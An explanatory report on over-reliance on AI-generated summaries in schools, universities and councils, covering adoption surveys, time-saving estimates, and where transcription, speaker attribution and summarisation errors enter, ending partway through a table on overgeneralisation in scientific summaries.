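# Over-reliance on AI-generated summaries in institutions, and how the tools are overseen

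## What AI summary tools are and why institutions adopt them

An AI summary is a shorter text that a language model writes from a longer one, such as a transcript, a report or a batch of letters from the public. Schools, universities, councils and government departments now use them in ordinary office work. People often read the summary instead of the original, so a mistake in it can affect a decision or end up in a file before anyone notices.

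A university department might hold its monthly meeting on Microsoft Teams, with twelve people attending and three absent. Soon after the call, the software produces a page of notes with a paragraph on each topic and a list of tasks with names beside them. The head of department skims the page and forwards it to all fifteen. The twelve who attended can use it as a reminder, but the other three have no other account of the meeting. If one of them sees her name beside the task of rewriting the module handbook by Friday, she will probably start rewriting it.

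An AI meeting assistant, or AI notetaker, is software that records or listens to a meeting, transcribes it and writes a summary, often with a to-do list. In *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, Bussewitz (2026) describes the recap of an hour-long video conference arriving within seconds. A summary's source is the recording, transcript or document it is based on, and a careful reader checks the summary against that source.

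Older summarising programs mostly copied important sentences from the source, whereas a language model writes new ones. Given any stretch of text, the model computes how likely each possible next word is (strictly, each next token, which may be a piece of a word). Its makers set its internal numbers by training it on a vast body of text, then adjust them further so that it follows instructions. To summarise a meeting, the software gives the model the transcript with an instruction such as "summarise this discussion and list the actions". The model computes a likely first word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with everything so far until the summary is finished. Because the transcript is part of the input, words that fit it usually get high probabilities. But the software does not check finished sentences against the transcript unless its maker adds a separate step to do so, and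 the same process produces wrong sentences that are as fluent as accurate ones.

### Meetings, documents and comments

Summarising meetings is the most familiar use. In late 2024 the UK's Department for Business and Trade gave 1,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, and asked them to keep a diary for one week. The department's report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), counts 1,424 uses in those diaries. Transcribing or summarising a meeting was the most common, with 234 uses.

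Staff also use the tools to condense documents. The same diaries list 153 cases of summarising emails and other written messages and 45 of summarising research. In these cases, the reader could open the original. Sometimes the software also chooses the source. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) explains that Copilot can search the files a user has permission to see, pull out relevant passages and write its answer from those. A summary made this way depends on what the search finds.

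Institutions also use summary tools to sort large sets of comments into themes. A council that consults residents on a road scheme, or a university that invites free-text answers in a student survey, may receive thousands of short texts from people who disagree with one another. Staff use the tool to avoid reading them all, so usually nobody can tell from memory that a theme is missing. The Government Digital Service found that policy teams in its trial struggled when their sources contained several contrasting opinions, as responses to a public consultation normally do.

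Checking takes more effort with each of these uses. Someone who sat through a meeting can compare the summary with their memory in a couple of minutes. Checking the summary of a report means reading at least part of the report, and checking an analysis of comments means repeating some of the analysis by hand.

### How the tools arrive

Many institutions acquire summary tools without seeking them out, because suppliers add them to software the institutions already use. Zoom and Microsoft have added summaries to meeting software that universities and public bodies already license, sometimes for an extra fee. Pitt Digital's *Approved AI Notetakers*, a notice from the University of Pittsburgh's IT department, covers two such features. In Teams, AI Notes appear automatically after a recorded or transcribed meeting for anyone with a Premium licence, while in Zoom the host starts the summary and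 decides whether participants receive it. Brown University's *AI-Generated Summaries in Teaching and Learning* warns instructors that students cannot opt out once the summary is running in a class. For *AI in Local Government*, Fenning (2026) reviewed 101 case studies and spoke to 35 people in and around British local government. He lists among the risks that suppliers will force AI on councils by adding it to products they already use.

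Other institutions buy a product made for the purpose. SchoolAI markets its *Notetaker* to American schools for teachers' team meetings, parent conferences and meetings about special education plans. Part of its pitch is that the tool runs under the data agreement a district has already signed with SchoolAI, unlike general notetakers, which were not designed for student information. SchoolAI deletes the audio after 48 hours, which protects privacy but means that nobody can check the transcript against the recording after that. The Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* describes a pilot in which 22 councils tested Minute, a tool that transcribes meetings and writes minutes, and shared their findings on calls every two weeks. Buying or piloting a product at least gives an institution a chance to ask questions before anyone records a meeting.

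The institution has no such point when a participant brings their own bot. The participant signs up with an outside notetaking service and links it to a calendar, and the service sends a bot that joins the call as an extra attendee. Everyone's words then go to a company that may have no contract with the institution. Pittsburgh approves no outside notetakers for university data. Fenning calls the wider habit of staff using tools their employer has not approved "shadow adoption."

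### How many people use them

The most useful figure comes from higher education, where a survey asked about summaries directly. For *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, surveyed 1,960 university staff and faculty between 29 September and 13 October 2025. It asked which of 30 possible uses of AI at work they had tried in the past six months. 61% had summarised long documents or meetings, just behind brainstorming and drafting emails. 39% had taken notes with AI, and 32% had analysed qualitative data, the listed use closest to sorting comments. Only 11% said that their institution required them to use AI, and 56% had done work with tools that their institution did not provide, though that figure includes chatbots and other tools as well as notetaking bots. Zoom, which sells an AI summary tool, paid for the work, though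 EDUCAUSE says that the company had no editorial influence. People who like AI may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

The published figures for schools are larger and vaguer. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports on a poll of 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world by TPT, an online marketplace for teaching materials. Four in five had used generative AI, and 17% named administrative tasks as a use, which could mean meeting notes or rotas. American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) reports that 94% of educators in a single US district used AI "in some capacity" and 56% used it regularly, with administrative tasks and messages to parents among the more common purposes. School leaders adopted the tools early. According to Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2025), 60% of the principals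 in a survey by the research organisation RAND used AI for administrative tasks such as writing emails. The survey data, reported in Kaufman, Woo and colleagues' *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, come from the 2023–24 school year, so the present share is probably higher.

The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 95% of responding English councils were using or exploring AI, though half of them were only at the beginning. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against generalising the result to the rest. Fiftyfive5's *The rise of Generative AI in local government* (2025), a survey of Australian council staff, reports that 58% have used generative AI for work. However, it also describes its respondents as employees who have used generative AI for work, so it is unclear what the 58% is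 a percentage of. Fenning's review found that note-taking, transcription and translation were councils' most prevalent uses of the technology.

Staff in these institutions commonly use AI, and summarising was among the most common uses in the one survey that covered it. None of these surveys measured how many summaries go to people who missed the meeting or how many are filed unchecked, which are the numbers that would matter most for judging the risk.

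### Why institutions want them

Institutions adopt these tools partly because of financial pressure. Fenning cites estimates that core funding per person for English councils fell by 18% in real terms between 2010 and 2024, while demand for services such as social care rose. Those conditions make a tool that promises to write up meetings attractive. Fenning judges the gains from note-taking and transcription to be significant, though he found little robust quantitative evidence on the effects of AI in councils.

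AI summaries can help people pay attention in meetings, since whoever takes the minutes can't fully take part. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions interviewed 19 staff who had used Copilot. Those in secretarial and administrative roles valued being able to join the discussion without constantly writing. Others used summaries to catch up after an absence. Brown University suggests a similar use for students who miss a class for a good reason, but adds that a summary does not fully replace attendance. Using the tool can also take some of an instructor's attention. Brown's guidance recommends that instructors pause to restate key points, partly so that the software captures them, and also reminds them to stay focused on their students.

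For some disabled staff and students, the benefit goes well beyond convenience. A trade ministry employee with a hearing disability described the strain of concentrating completely in every meeting. With Copilot running, the employee could take a sip of water without worrying about missing something, and could look up a point and contribute when it had previously felt safer to stay quiet. A colleague with ADHD said the tool had "levelled the playing field". A Department for Work and Pensions user with ADHD found it easier to focus when many people were talking at once. The Government Digital Service lists accessibility among the main themes of its feedback, although the dyslexic and dyspraxic users it quotes mostly praised help with writing.

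The statistical evidence for these accounts is thin. In the trade ministry's pilot, neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot, a difference that was significant at the 95% confidence level, but their higher satisfaction was significant only at the 90% level. Deaf and hard-of-hearing staff showed no significant difference on either measure. The pilot had 300 usable diaries in total, so it could easily have missed a real effect in a small group. The interviews are still good evidence that the tool changed some people's working days.

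Brown University tells instructors that, for students with accommodations, AI summaries should supplement notes or transcripts, not replace them, because a summary may omit or distort what happened in class. A student who needs a summary because they could not hear part of a discussion cannot check that part from memory, which is a reason for someone else to review it.

### How much time they save

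The most widely circulated figure in Britain for the time Copilot saves its users is 26 minutes a day. It comes from a Government Digital Service trial in which 12 public bodies shared 20,000 Copilot licences between the end of September and the end of December 2024. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users answered a survey that asked how much time they saved each day, choosing from ranges that went from "none or less than 5 minutes" up to more than an hour. The analysts averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The result is an average of users' own estimates, and the trial had no comparison group.

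The Department for Work and Pensions tried to produce a better estimate. It surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 without about the time they spent on eight routine tasks, and used regression to adjust for differences such as grade, age and type of job. It estimated that staff with licences saved 19 minutes a day. The estimated saving was 24 minutes for summarising information or research and 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings, the smallest of the eight.

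These numbers are less reliable than they look. Staff got their licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, and the department took no measurements before the trial began. The estimate was about 11 minutes before the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, and 19 minutes after. The 19 minutes is also an average of eight task estimates. Added together, they would make Copilot appear to save more than two and a half hours a day, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than one hour. It seems wiser to read the minutes as a difference between two groups' survey answers than as a measure of time actually saved.

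Staff at the Department for Business and Trade estimated in diaries that Copilot saved 1.2 hours each time they used it to transcribe or summarise a meeting. The figure fell to 0.7 hours when evaluators counted time spent on unused output, and on tasks people did only because they had the tool, as lost. The evaluators also timed eleven people at work, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst score the results blind. Copilot users took an average of 12 minutes 37 seconds to summarise reports, against 41 minutes 34 seconds for the others, and scored 4 out of 5 for accuracy, against 2.5. These differences are large, but they come from only a handful of people. The sessions also gave a reason to distrust the diaries, because diarists had reported saving time on data analysis, while the Copilot users observed doing it were slower and less accurate than the others. None of the observed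 tasks was a meeting summary, so the evidence for the most popular use comes only from staff's own estimates.

Larger studies use measured data but answer a narrower question. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) and its companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), use an experiment that assigned Copilot licences at random. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* reports that firms kept to the random allocation for at least six months and that 38% of those with a licence used it in a given week. The researchers measured time from usage records collected by Microsoft's software, rather than relying on estimates. But *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* notes that these records contain nothing about what people wrote and cover only meetings held in Teams. They can therefore show whether people spend less time in meetings, but not whether a summary was right.

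Saving time does not necessarily lead to more or better work. The trade ministry found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on this, and the Government Digital Service could not establish how people used the time they saved. In universities, only 13% of EDUCAUSE's respondents said their institution measures the return on its AI tools. All three British trials ended by March 2025, and newer versions of the software may perform better or worse.

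Estimates of the time saved are hard to interpret because some of the saving may come from skipping checks. In 48% of the meeting entries in the trade ministry's diaries, staff said that quality assurance took less time with Copilot than without it. The drafts may have been good, or staff may have checked them less carefully. The pilot's evaluators noted that checking was inconsistent across users and tasks, and at least one person at the Department for Work and Pensions found that verifying the output took so long that doing the job by hand would have been better.

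### When use becomes over-reliance

Over-reliance means acting on an AI output without checking it as carefully as its error rate and the stakes require. This doesn't depend on how often someone uses the tool. A person who summarises six meetings a day may still check the summaries enough, and acting on even one summary without enough checking is over-reliance.

A little arithmetic makes the idea more exact. Let *p* be the chance that a summary contains an error that matters, *c* the catch rate (the share of such errors that a check finds), *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *k* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

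*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Suppose, for illustration, that one summary in 50 contains such an error and that a five-minute check finds half of them. Then *p* × *c*, the chance that a check catches an error, is one in 100, and the check is worthwhile if an undetected error would waste more than 500 minutes of somebody's time, a little over eight hours. A wrong name on a room booking wastes perhaps ten minutes, so reading the whole transcript to prevent it would not be worthwhile. A wrong line in a student's file about the support a school has agreed to provide could do far more harm than the loss of eight hours, and much of that harm would fall on someone other than the person who skipped the check.

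Fenning's account of councils fits this reasoning. He writes that notes and transcripts are typically "good enough" and easy for officers to review, whereas AI is impractical for other work where supervision costs too much or an error would be too severe. The formula is hard to apply because institutions seldom know *p* or *c* for the tools they use, and users' impressions are a poor substitute. In the Department for Work and Pensions survey, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. The interviews suggest that much of this confidence came from users already knowing the material, so they could check the output against it in a way that readers who missed the meeting can't.

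One interviewee in that evaluation said, "I barely have to update the notes." That may be perfectly sensible for someone who attended the meeting, took a few notes too (as this interviewee did) and needed a record of a routine discussion. The same habit would be over-reliance in someone who had missed the meeting or was writing up a disciplinary hearing. The lecturer who has just learned from a summary that she must rewrite the handbook by Friday should check with a one-line message to the head of department before she starts.

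## How a recorded meeting becomes a summary, and where errors enter

An AI meeting assistant records the audio, transcribes it, identifies who spoke, condenses the transcript, picks out decisions and tasks, then titles the summary and sends it to people. Each stage works from the previous stage's output, so later stages rarely recover a word that an earlier one missed. Some newer models process the audio directly and skip the written transcript, but thinking in stages still helps to trace where a mistake came from.

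### Recording the sound

The process starts with an audio recording of the meeting. On a call where everyone wears a headset, the software can receive each voice separately. In a shared room, one microphone may have to pick up everyone, along with echo and background noise. People at the far end of the table are quieter, and some people talk at the same time. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) compares machine and human transcripts of recordings made around young children. Where speech overlapped, the software often transcribed only the louder speaker, while human transcribers typically got both. In a meeting, the software could similarly miss a quiet objection made while the chair is already moving on.

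The recording can also start too early or too late. In *What best practices should I follow when using Zoom AI Companion?*, Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia tells staff to switch the tool on only when the formal meeting begins, because it transcribes all conversation, including talk unrelated to the meeting. If they switch it on late, the summary can't cover decisions the group made before the recording started.

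### Turning speech into text

Next, the software turns the audio into a running transcript. It measures how the sound changes from moment to moment and computes which words most probably produced it. Many current systems also take account of the words they have already written, much as a language model does. This helps with unclear audio, because "fee increase" is a more likely phrase than "sea increase", but it can also replace something unusual that a person said with something more ordinary. The researchers who compared the recordings of young children found that the software made small changes to grammar and style, adding or dropping words so that the text better matched the wording its language model rated as likely.

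Engineers measure the accuracy of a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Suppose the chair of a meeting says "the committee did not approve the fee increase for 2027". If the software leaves out "not", the transcript records that the committee approved the increase. That is one deletion in ten words, so the word error rate is 10%.

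Suppose instead that the software keeps "not" but drops "for" and both uses of "the". The result, "committee did not approve fee increase 2027", would mislead nobody, but its error rate is 30%, three times as high. Word error rate counts every word equally, so it can't distinguish a harmless slip from a material error, meaning one that could change a decision, a duty or what is on record about a person. A 16-minute meeting contains roughly 2,900 words, so a 10% error rate means about 290 mistakes, and the rate doesn't show whether a missing "not" is among them.

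In *OSynth* (2026), Porada, Tripathi and colleagues at Otter.ai, which sells an AI notetaker, measured how misleading an average word error rate can be. They generated artificial organisations with staff, projects, emails and 570 hours of synthetic meeting audio, so they knew exactly what each meeting contained. They ran 238 meetings through two systems, one using OpenAI's models and the other Google's Gemini models. Given only the audio, the OpenAI system had a word error rate of 16% and recovered 68% of the numbers and dates, while the Gemini system had an error rate of 10% and recovered 96%.

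The researchers also gave the systems slides, emails, staff lists and samples of each person's voice. The OpenAI system's word error rate fell only from 16% to 14%, a change within the margin of error, but it now recovered 88% of the numbers and dates. It correctly transcribed "pacs.008", the name of a type of payment message, which it had previously transcribed as "PAX eight". Two transcripts with nearly the same error rate can differ a lot in the details that people act on. The voices were synthetic, so the researchers warn that their exact figures may not apply to natural speech. Even so, supplying an agenda and a list of names looks like an easy way to improve transcripts where a tool accepts them.

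### Words that nobody spoke

Transcription software sometimes invents text. The best-known evidence concerns Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions included text with no basis in the audio, and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recounts these findings and adds that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses.

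Researchers have since tested Whisper on recordings that contain no speech. Word error rate can't be calculated for these recordings because it divides by the number of words spoken, so researchers count how often the model writes anything. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), it did so in 40.3% of 301,317 attempts. Two-thirds of these invented outputs came from 1,270 recurring ones, so a filter for stock phrases might remove many of them. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) compares a small version of Whisper with a large one, large-v3, on several collections of noises. The large model did somewhat better on some sounds and much worse on others. On the test recordings, the small model produced text for between 67% and 82% of clips, depending on the collection, and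 the large one for between 74% and 95%.

None of these percentages is the chance that a set of meeting notes contains invented words. Meetings are mostly speech, and many tools try to detect and skip silence. But the invented words are often repeated acknowledgements, which can matter in a meeting. If the chair asks whether anyone objects and nobody answers, an invented "okay" would look like consent.

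### Whose words come out wrong

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. Suppose ten people each say the same number of words in a meeting, and the software gets 5% of the words wrong for nine of them and 30% for the tenth. The overall error rate is only 7.5%, even though the transcript is a poor record of what the tenth person said.

Newer speech recognition software still makes more errors with some accents than with others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people reading prepared texts. In each set, they compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against southern British, to 26 points,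 for Vietnamese-accented English against American.

The gap narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the set with Irish speakers, it had begun to widen again with the latest systems. In one case, the error rate for a minority accent rose by 65 points from one system to the next. Choosing the worst accent each time shows how bad the problem can get, not what a typical speaker with an accent should expect. But a university that tests a tool once can't assume that the next system will transcribe its international staff and students any more accurately.

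Native speakers of less favoured dialects face the same problem. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites an older test of five commercial systems in which the error rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. It also reports that a large version of Whisper got 89% of words wrong in Jamaican Patois. A smaller version trained on recordings of Patois got 30% wrong, so much of the gap comes from what developers choose to train on.

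Some errors affect grammar that carries meaning. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), in its review of earlier research, reports that systems fail to recognise the habitual "be" of African American English. In that dialect, "he be late" means that he is often late, not that he is late today. The difference would matter in a note about a pupil's attendance.

Children's speech is even harder to transcribe, partly because their pronunciation is less stable and their pace less regular. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) describes a system with word error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five in preschool classrooms. In recordings from American homes, the rates were 30–37% for adults and 21–111% for children. (A rate can exceed 100% because words the software adds also count as errors.) *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing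 Children's Reading* (2026), which covers a reading app in the Malian language Bambara, reports that children under ten remained the main source of errors even after the developers trained the model further.

There is less evidence on speech impairments. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) cites earlier studies in which dysarthria (slurred or slow speech) cut recognition accuracy to as low as 50–60%. Up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria. These figures are second-hand and don't come from meetings, but they suggest a particular risk when a school records a meeting about a disabled pupil's support with the pupil present, because the tool may be least reliable for the pupil whose file will contain the summary.

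### Working out who spoke

Speaker attribution uses the audio to divide the transcript into turns and give each one a speaker label. In a step called diarisation, the software finds stretches of speech, computes numbers that describe the voice in each, and groups stretches with similar numbers. It labels the groups "speaker 1", "speaker 2" and so on. Names then come from the account a person used to join the call, a stored sample of their voice, or a guess based on what others call them.

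If everyone joins from their own laptop, the software can mostly identify speakers by their accounts, but if six people sit round one laptop while three others dial in, it has to separate the six by voice. SJU recommends not using Zoom's tool in such hybrid meetings because it has trouble identifying who is speaking.

*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reviews two competitions in which research teams transcribed conversations from microphones placed away from the speakers. The teams were scored on a stricter version of word error rate, in which a word attributed to the wrong speaker counts as two errors because it is missing from one person's speech and extra in another's. On informal conversations among four people moving between rooms, even the best systems had error rates above 30%. On office meetings, error rates ranged from about 11% for the best entry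 to about 70% for the worst. Miscounting the speakers was particularly harmful because later steps relied on the count. If a tool detects only five of six speakers, it has to attribute the sixth person's words to someone else.

Short remarks are also easy to attribute to the wrong person. In *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025), the software sometimes joined one person's brief remark to another person's longer one, though the brief remark could hold the main point. If a teacher says "I can't support that" and the head then speaks for a minute, the software may attribute the objection to the head.

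The labels may also change between meetings. In the artificial meetings at Otter.ai, the OpenAI system gave the same person the same name across meetings only 22% of the time from sound alone, and 48% of the time with staff lists and voice samples. It called one employee, Devon Ashby, "Bevan" and later "Devin" before using the staff list to correct his name. Anyone who searched those summaries for Devon Ashby's commitments would have missed some of them.

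### Condensing a discussion

A language model then takes the labelled transcript and an instruction, and writes a summary of perhaps a page. Summarising a meeting is harder than summarising an article, which usually has one voice, an order and a stated conclusion. In a meeting, someone may oppose a proposal and accept it half an hour later. A group may make a decision by saying "right, let's do that then", where "that" refers to something from several minutes earlier. A remark such as "I suppose we could move it to May" may be a suggestion, a concession or a joke. Tone often shows which, but most of it is missing from the transcript. The University of Minnesota's *ZoomMate and risks of third-party AI tools* warns that the tools can't understand tone, and tells staff never to use them to quote or paraphrase what someone said.

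*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), which covers 28 systems, checks summaries for fabrications and omissions. To find fabrications, it splits each summary into single facts and uses another language model to check whether the conversation supports each one. To find omissions, it matches key facts from the conversation against the sentences of the summary. *What's Wrong?* (2024) distinguishes total omission, where a topic is absent, from partial omission, where the summary mentions the topic without capturing the detail. Partial omission may be harder to notice, because a sentence such as "The committee discussed fees" suggests that the summary covers fees, even if it leaves out the decision.

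*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent count of errors. Its authors work at Microsoft, which sells Copilot. They used transcripts of 20 meetings held by product design teams, research groups and parliamentary bodies. For each meeting, one language model wrote up to 200 questions that a participant might ask, and the model under test answered them from the transcript. A separate program, also built on a language model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and an answer failed if it scored 3 or less on either. GPT-4.1-mini failed on 15.3% of questions, GPT-4.1 on 10.1% and GPT-5.2-chat on 5.2%.

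The researchers sorted the failures into eight types. The counts below come from their published percentages, and each model answered roughly 3,400 questions.

| Type of failure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague remark turned into a definite claim | 148 | 86 | 52 |
| Number or "complete" list without support | 66 | 75 | 36 |
| Words given to the wrong speaker | 102 | 47 | 19 |
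| Tentative outcome presented as decided | 65 | 61 | 15 |
| Invented or over-specific task | 52 | 29 | 28 |
| Wrong order of events | 46 | 29 | 15 |
| Wrong motive or reason | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| Unsupported list of who took part | 20 | 8 | 7 |

In most of these failures, a model stated something more firmly or exactly than the speakers did. The models worked from existing transcripts, so these errors arose after transcription. A real tool would also make transcription errors.

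The failure rates come from answers to questions, not from ordinary summaries, and the program that wrote the questions learned which kinds caused trouble and asked more of them. In a side experiment with five of the meetings, this method produced failures on 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% when the program chose question types at random. The scoring program also makes mistakes. In a check against ratings by another company's model, it found 81% of the bad answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were bad. The ranking of error types is probably more reliable than the totals.

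The type of meeting mattered too. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 7.0% of questions about design meetings, 5.8% about research meetings and 3.4% about parliamentary sessions, where people take turns and speak formally. But 41% of the parliamentary failures were severe, compared with less than a quarter in the other groups. A formally chaired council meeting may therefore suit these tools better than a staff meeting full of interruptions, but its summary still needs checking.

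### How rewriting hides an error

In the fee example, the faulty transcript reads "the committee did approve the fee increase for 2027". The "did" is slightly odd and might lead a careful reader to check the recording. The language model then condenses the line to "The committee approved the fee increase for 2027", which reads better but removes the clue to the error.

*SAUCE* (2026) traces a similar error in a recorded Spanish conversation about a man named Carlos, who had not received assistance. When software translated an accurate transcript, the summary described Carlos as not receiving attention. When software did both the transcription and the translation, the summary described him as showing a lack of interest, as if he had not wanted help. Other details were weakened or lost. A man who was buying a car and learning to drive was described only as planning to buy a car. A reader without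 the recording would have no particular reason to doubt any of this.

The organisers of the transcription competitions tested the effect more broadly. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write summaries of about 200 words from the teams' transcripts of short office meetings, then scored the summaries with several automatic methods. The transcripts' error rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%, but the summaries' scores differed little. Fluency hardly varied, even when the organisers had deliberately ruined the transcript.

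Language models can often recover from transcription errors, because people repeat themselves and a garbled word can be worked out from the sentences around it. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* suggests that they are very good at this. But in one test the organisers reassigned the speaker label of every remark at random, and the scores showed no appreciable drop. They saw a clear drop only when they deleted half the words, with or without scrambling the labels. The instructions had asked for a summary of who said what, so the summaries made from scrambled labels very probably credited many points to the wrong people. It seems more likely that the scores missed these errors than that the model corrected them. The scores did capture some of the damage, since the one for factual consistency fell somewhat as error rates rose, with a correlation of about −0.54.

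The Otter.ai tests also show that how well a summary reads is a poor guide to its accuracy. Working from audio alone, the OpenAI system produced summaries that scored 4.6 out of 5 for coherence but 3.1 for faithfulness to what happened. The Gemini system's summaries of eight real meetings scored a perfect 5 for coherence but 3.5 for faithfulness. Language models did the scoring, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution.

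*Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025) compared summaries made from machine and human transcripts of conversations in African-accented English, including medical consultations. The two sets showed no significant difference on a measure of general similarity in meaning, but when a language model judged them in more detail, those from machine transcripts scored 2 to 5 points lower on average. Medical experts who didn't know which summaries were which ranked the leading AI summaries above the reference ones, mainly because the AI summaries kept more of the key facts. So an AI summary made from an accurate transcript may well be better than a busy professional's notes.

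Buying a stronger language model won't necessarily make up for a bad transcript. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested how well several models answered spoken questions after transcription. The models differed in ability, but transcription errors reduced their performance by similar amounts, and a single wrong character could change the question. Adding a disclaimer to the models' instructions barely helped one model and made the other two slightly worse. The test used synthetic voices asking questions in Korean, so the result may not apply fully to meetings in English. But if "not" is missing from a meeting transcript and nobody mentions the decision again, the model has no information it can use to restore the word.

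### Picking out decisions and tasks

Most tools also turn the transcript into a list of actions, each usually with a person, a task and perhaps a deadline. This format may encourage errors because people in meetings often leave one of these open, and a task list looks incomplete without all three.

Khairy and colleagues describe a type of failure in which a model infers owners, commitments or due dates from general discussion. This may have happened to the lecturer with the module handbook to rewrite. Perhaps the head of department said that someone ought to look at the handbook, another colleague mentioned Friday, and the lecturer said she had some ideas. The tool could have combined these remarks into an instruction that nobody gave.

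Better models may not solve the problem quickly. In the tests, GPT-5.2-chat made about half as many errors overall as GPT-4.1. Wrongly attributed remarks fell from 47 to 19, and tentative outcomes presented as decisions fell from 61 to 15, but invented tasks fell only from 29 to 28. An institution that upgrades its software could therefore get summaries that are better in most respects but still lead people to do work that nobody assigned.

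A summary may list a real task but assign it to the wrong person. In their artificial meetings, Porada and colleagues found that the OpenAI system named the right person for 49% of tasks from audio alone, with partial credit for a nearly correct name. With staff lists, emails and voice samples, it reached 69%. The Gemini system, which got credit only for exact names, went from 7% to 63%. Even with the extra information, both systems fell well short of the accuracy most people would expect from a list of who is doing what. Accuracy should be higher than the audio-only figures on calls where everyone has their own login.

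### Titles and circulation

Finally, the tool titles the summary, may divide the recording into chapters, and stores or sends the result. It draws on the finished text and on details such as the meeting's name and the invitation list. None of the studies above measured errors at this stage, but some are easy to foresee. A recurring invitation may still carry the name of an old project. A chapter heading such as "Budget approved" can be wrong even if the text under it is right, and many people will read only the heading. In Alaska, a school board summary carried the wrong label. The University of Minnesota tells staff to check chapters as well as the summary for accuracy, and warns that the tool may get people's pronouns wrong if they haven't set them in their Zoom accounts.

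A remark that was harmless in a meeting can do damage once the summary is shared. People may think little of chatting about a colleague's illness before the meeting starts, but it may matter much more when an absent manager reads about it in the summary. SJU asks staff to remove personal conversation before they share a summary, which only works if someone sees the summary before it goes out. Minnesota advises against starting summaries automatically. If a tool emails its summary to everyone invited, correcting the stored version later does not correct the emailed copies.

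## What is lost when AI condenses documents and public comments

Summarising a written document avoids the transcription errors that affect meeting summaries. But a summary has to leave out most of the text, and the omissions can mislead a reader even if the original supports every sentence in the summary.

A hypothetical evaluation covers a reading scheme in five primary schools. It found that, in the three schools that finished the trial, Year 4 pupils who were behind in reading and attended at least 20 sessions made two months' more progress than similar pupils who didn't attend. Other pupils made no extra progress. Two schools dropped out because the sessions took children out of science lessons. An AI summary might read: "The scheme improves pupils' reading. Some schools reported timetabling challenges. Schools should consider wider adoption."

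The first sentence of the summary isn't exactly false, because the children who gained were pupils, but it leaves out the year group, the low starting point, the 20 sessions and the size of the gain. Its present tense also makes the result of one trial sound like a settled fact. The second sentence mentions a difficulty, but not that two schools gave up because of it. The report never made the recommendation, though it seems to follow from the rest of the summary. A head teacher who read only the summary might buy the scheme for a whole year group, most of whom would get nothing from it.

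### Findings that become broader

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested how often language models broaden findings in this way. The study compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of these, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary ones such as *Nature* and *Science*.

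The researchers classed a text as having a "generalised conclusion" if it had any of three features. The first was a generic claim, such as "parental warmth is protective", which has no number or word like "many" to limit whom it covers. The second was a result stated in the present tense, since "the drug lowers blood pressure" is a broader claim than "the drug lowered blood pressure". The third was a recommendation to do something. Two people coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them with good agreement. The researchers always used the original text as the standard and didn't judge whether the evidence could have supported a broader claim.

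Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise them, 65 of its summaries had one, and they reported the difference as an overgeneralisation rate of 45%. The study's headline range of 26–73% covers three newer models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) and several prompts. The table shows how many more generalised conclusions some models' summaries contained than the abstracts did.

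| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

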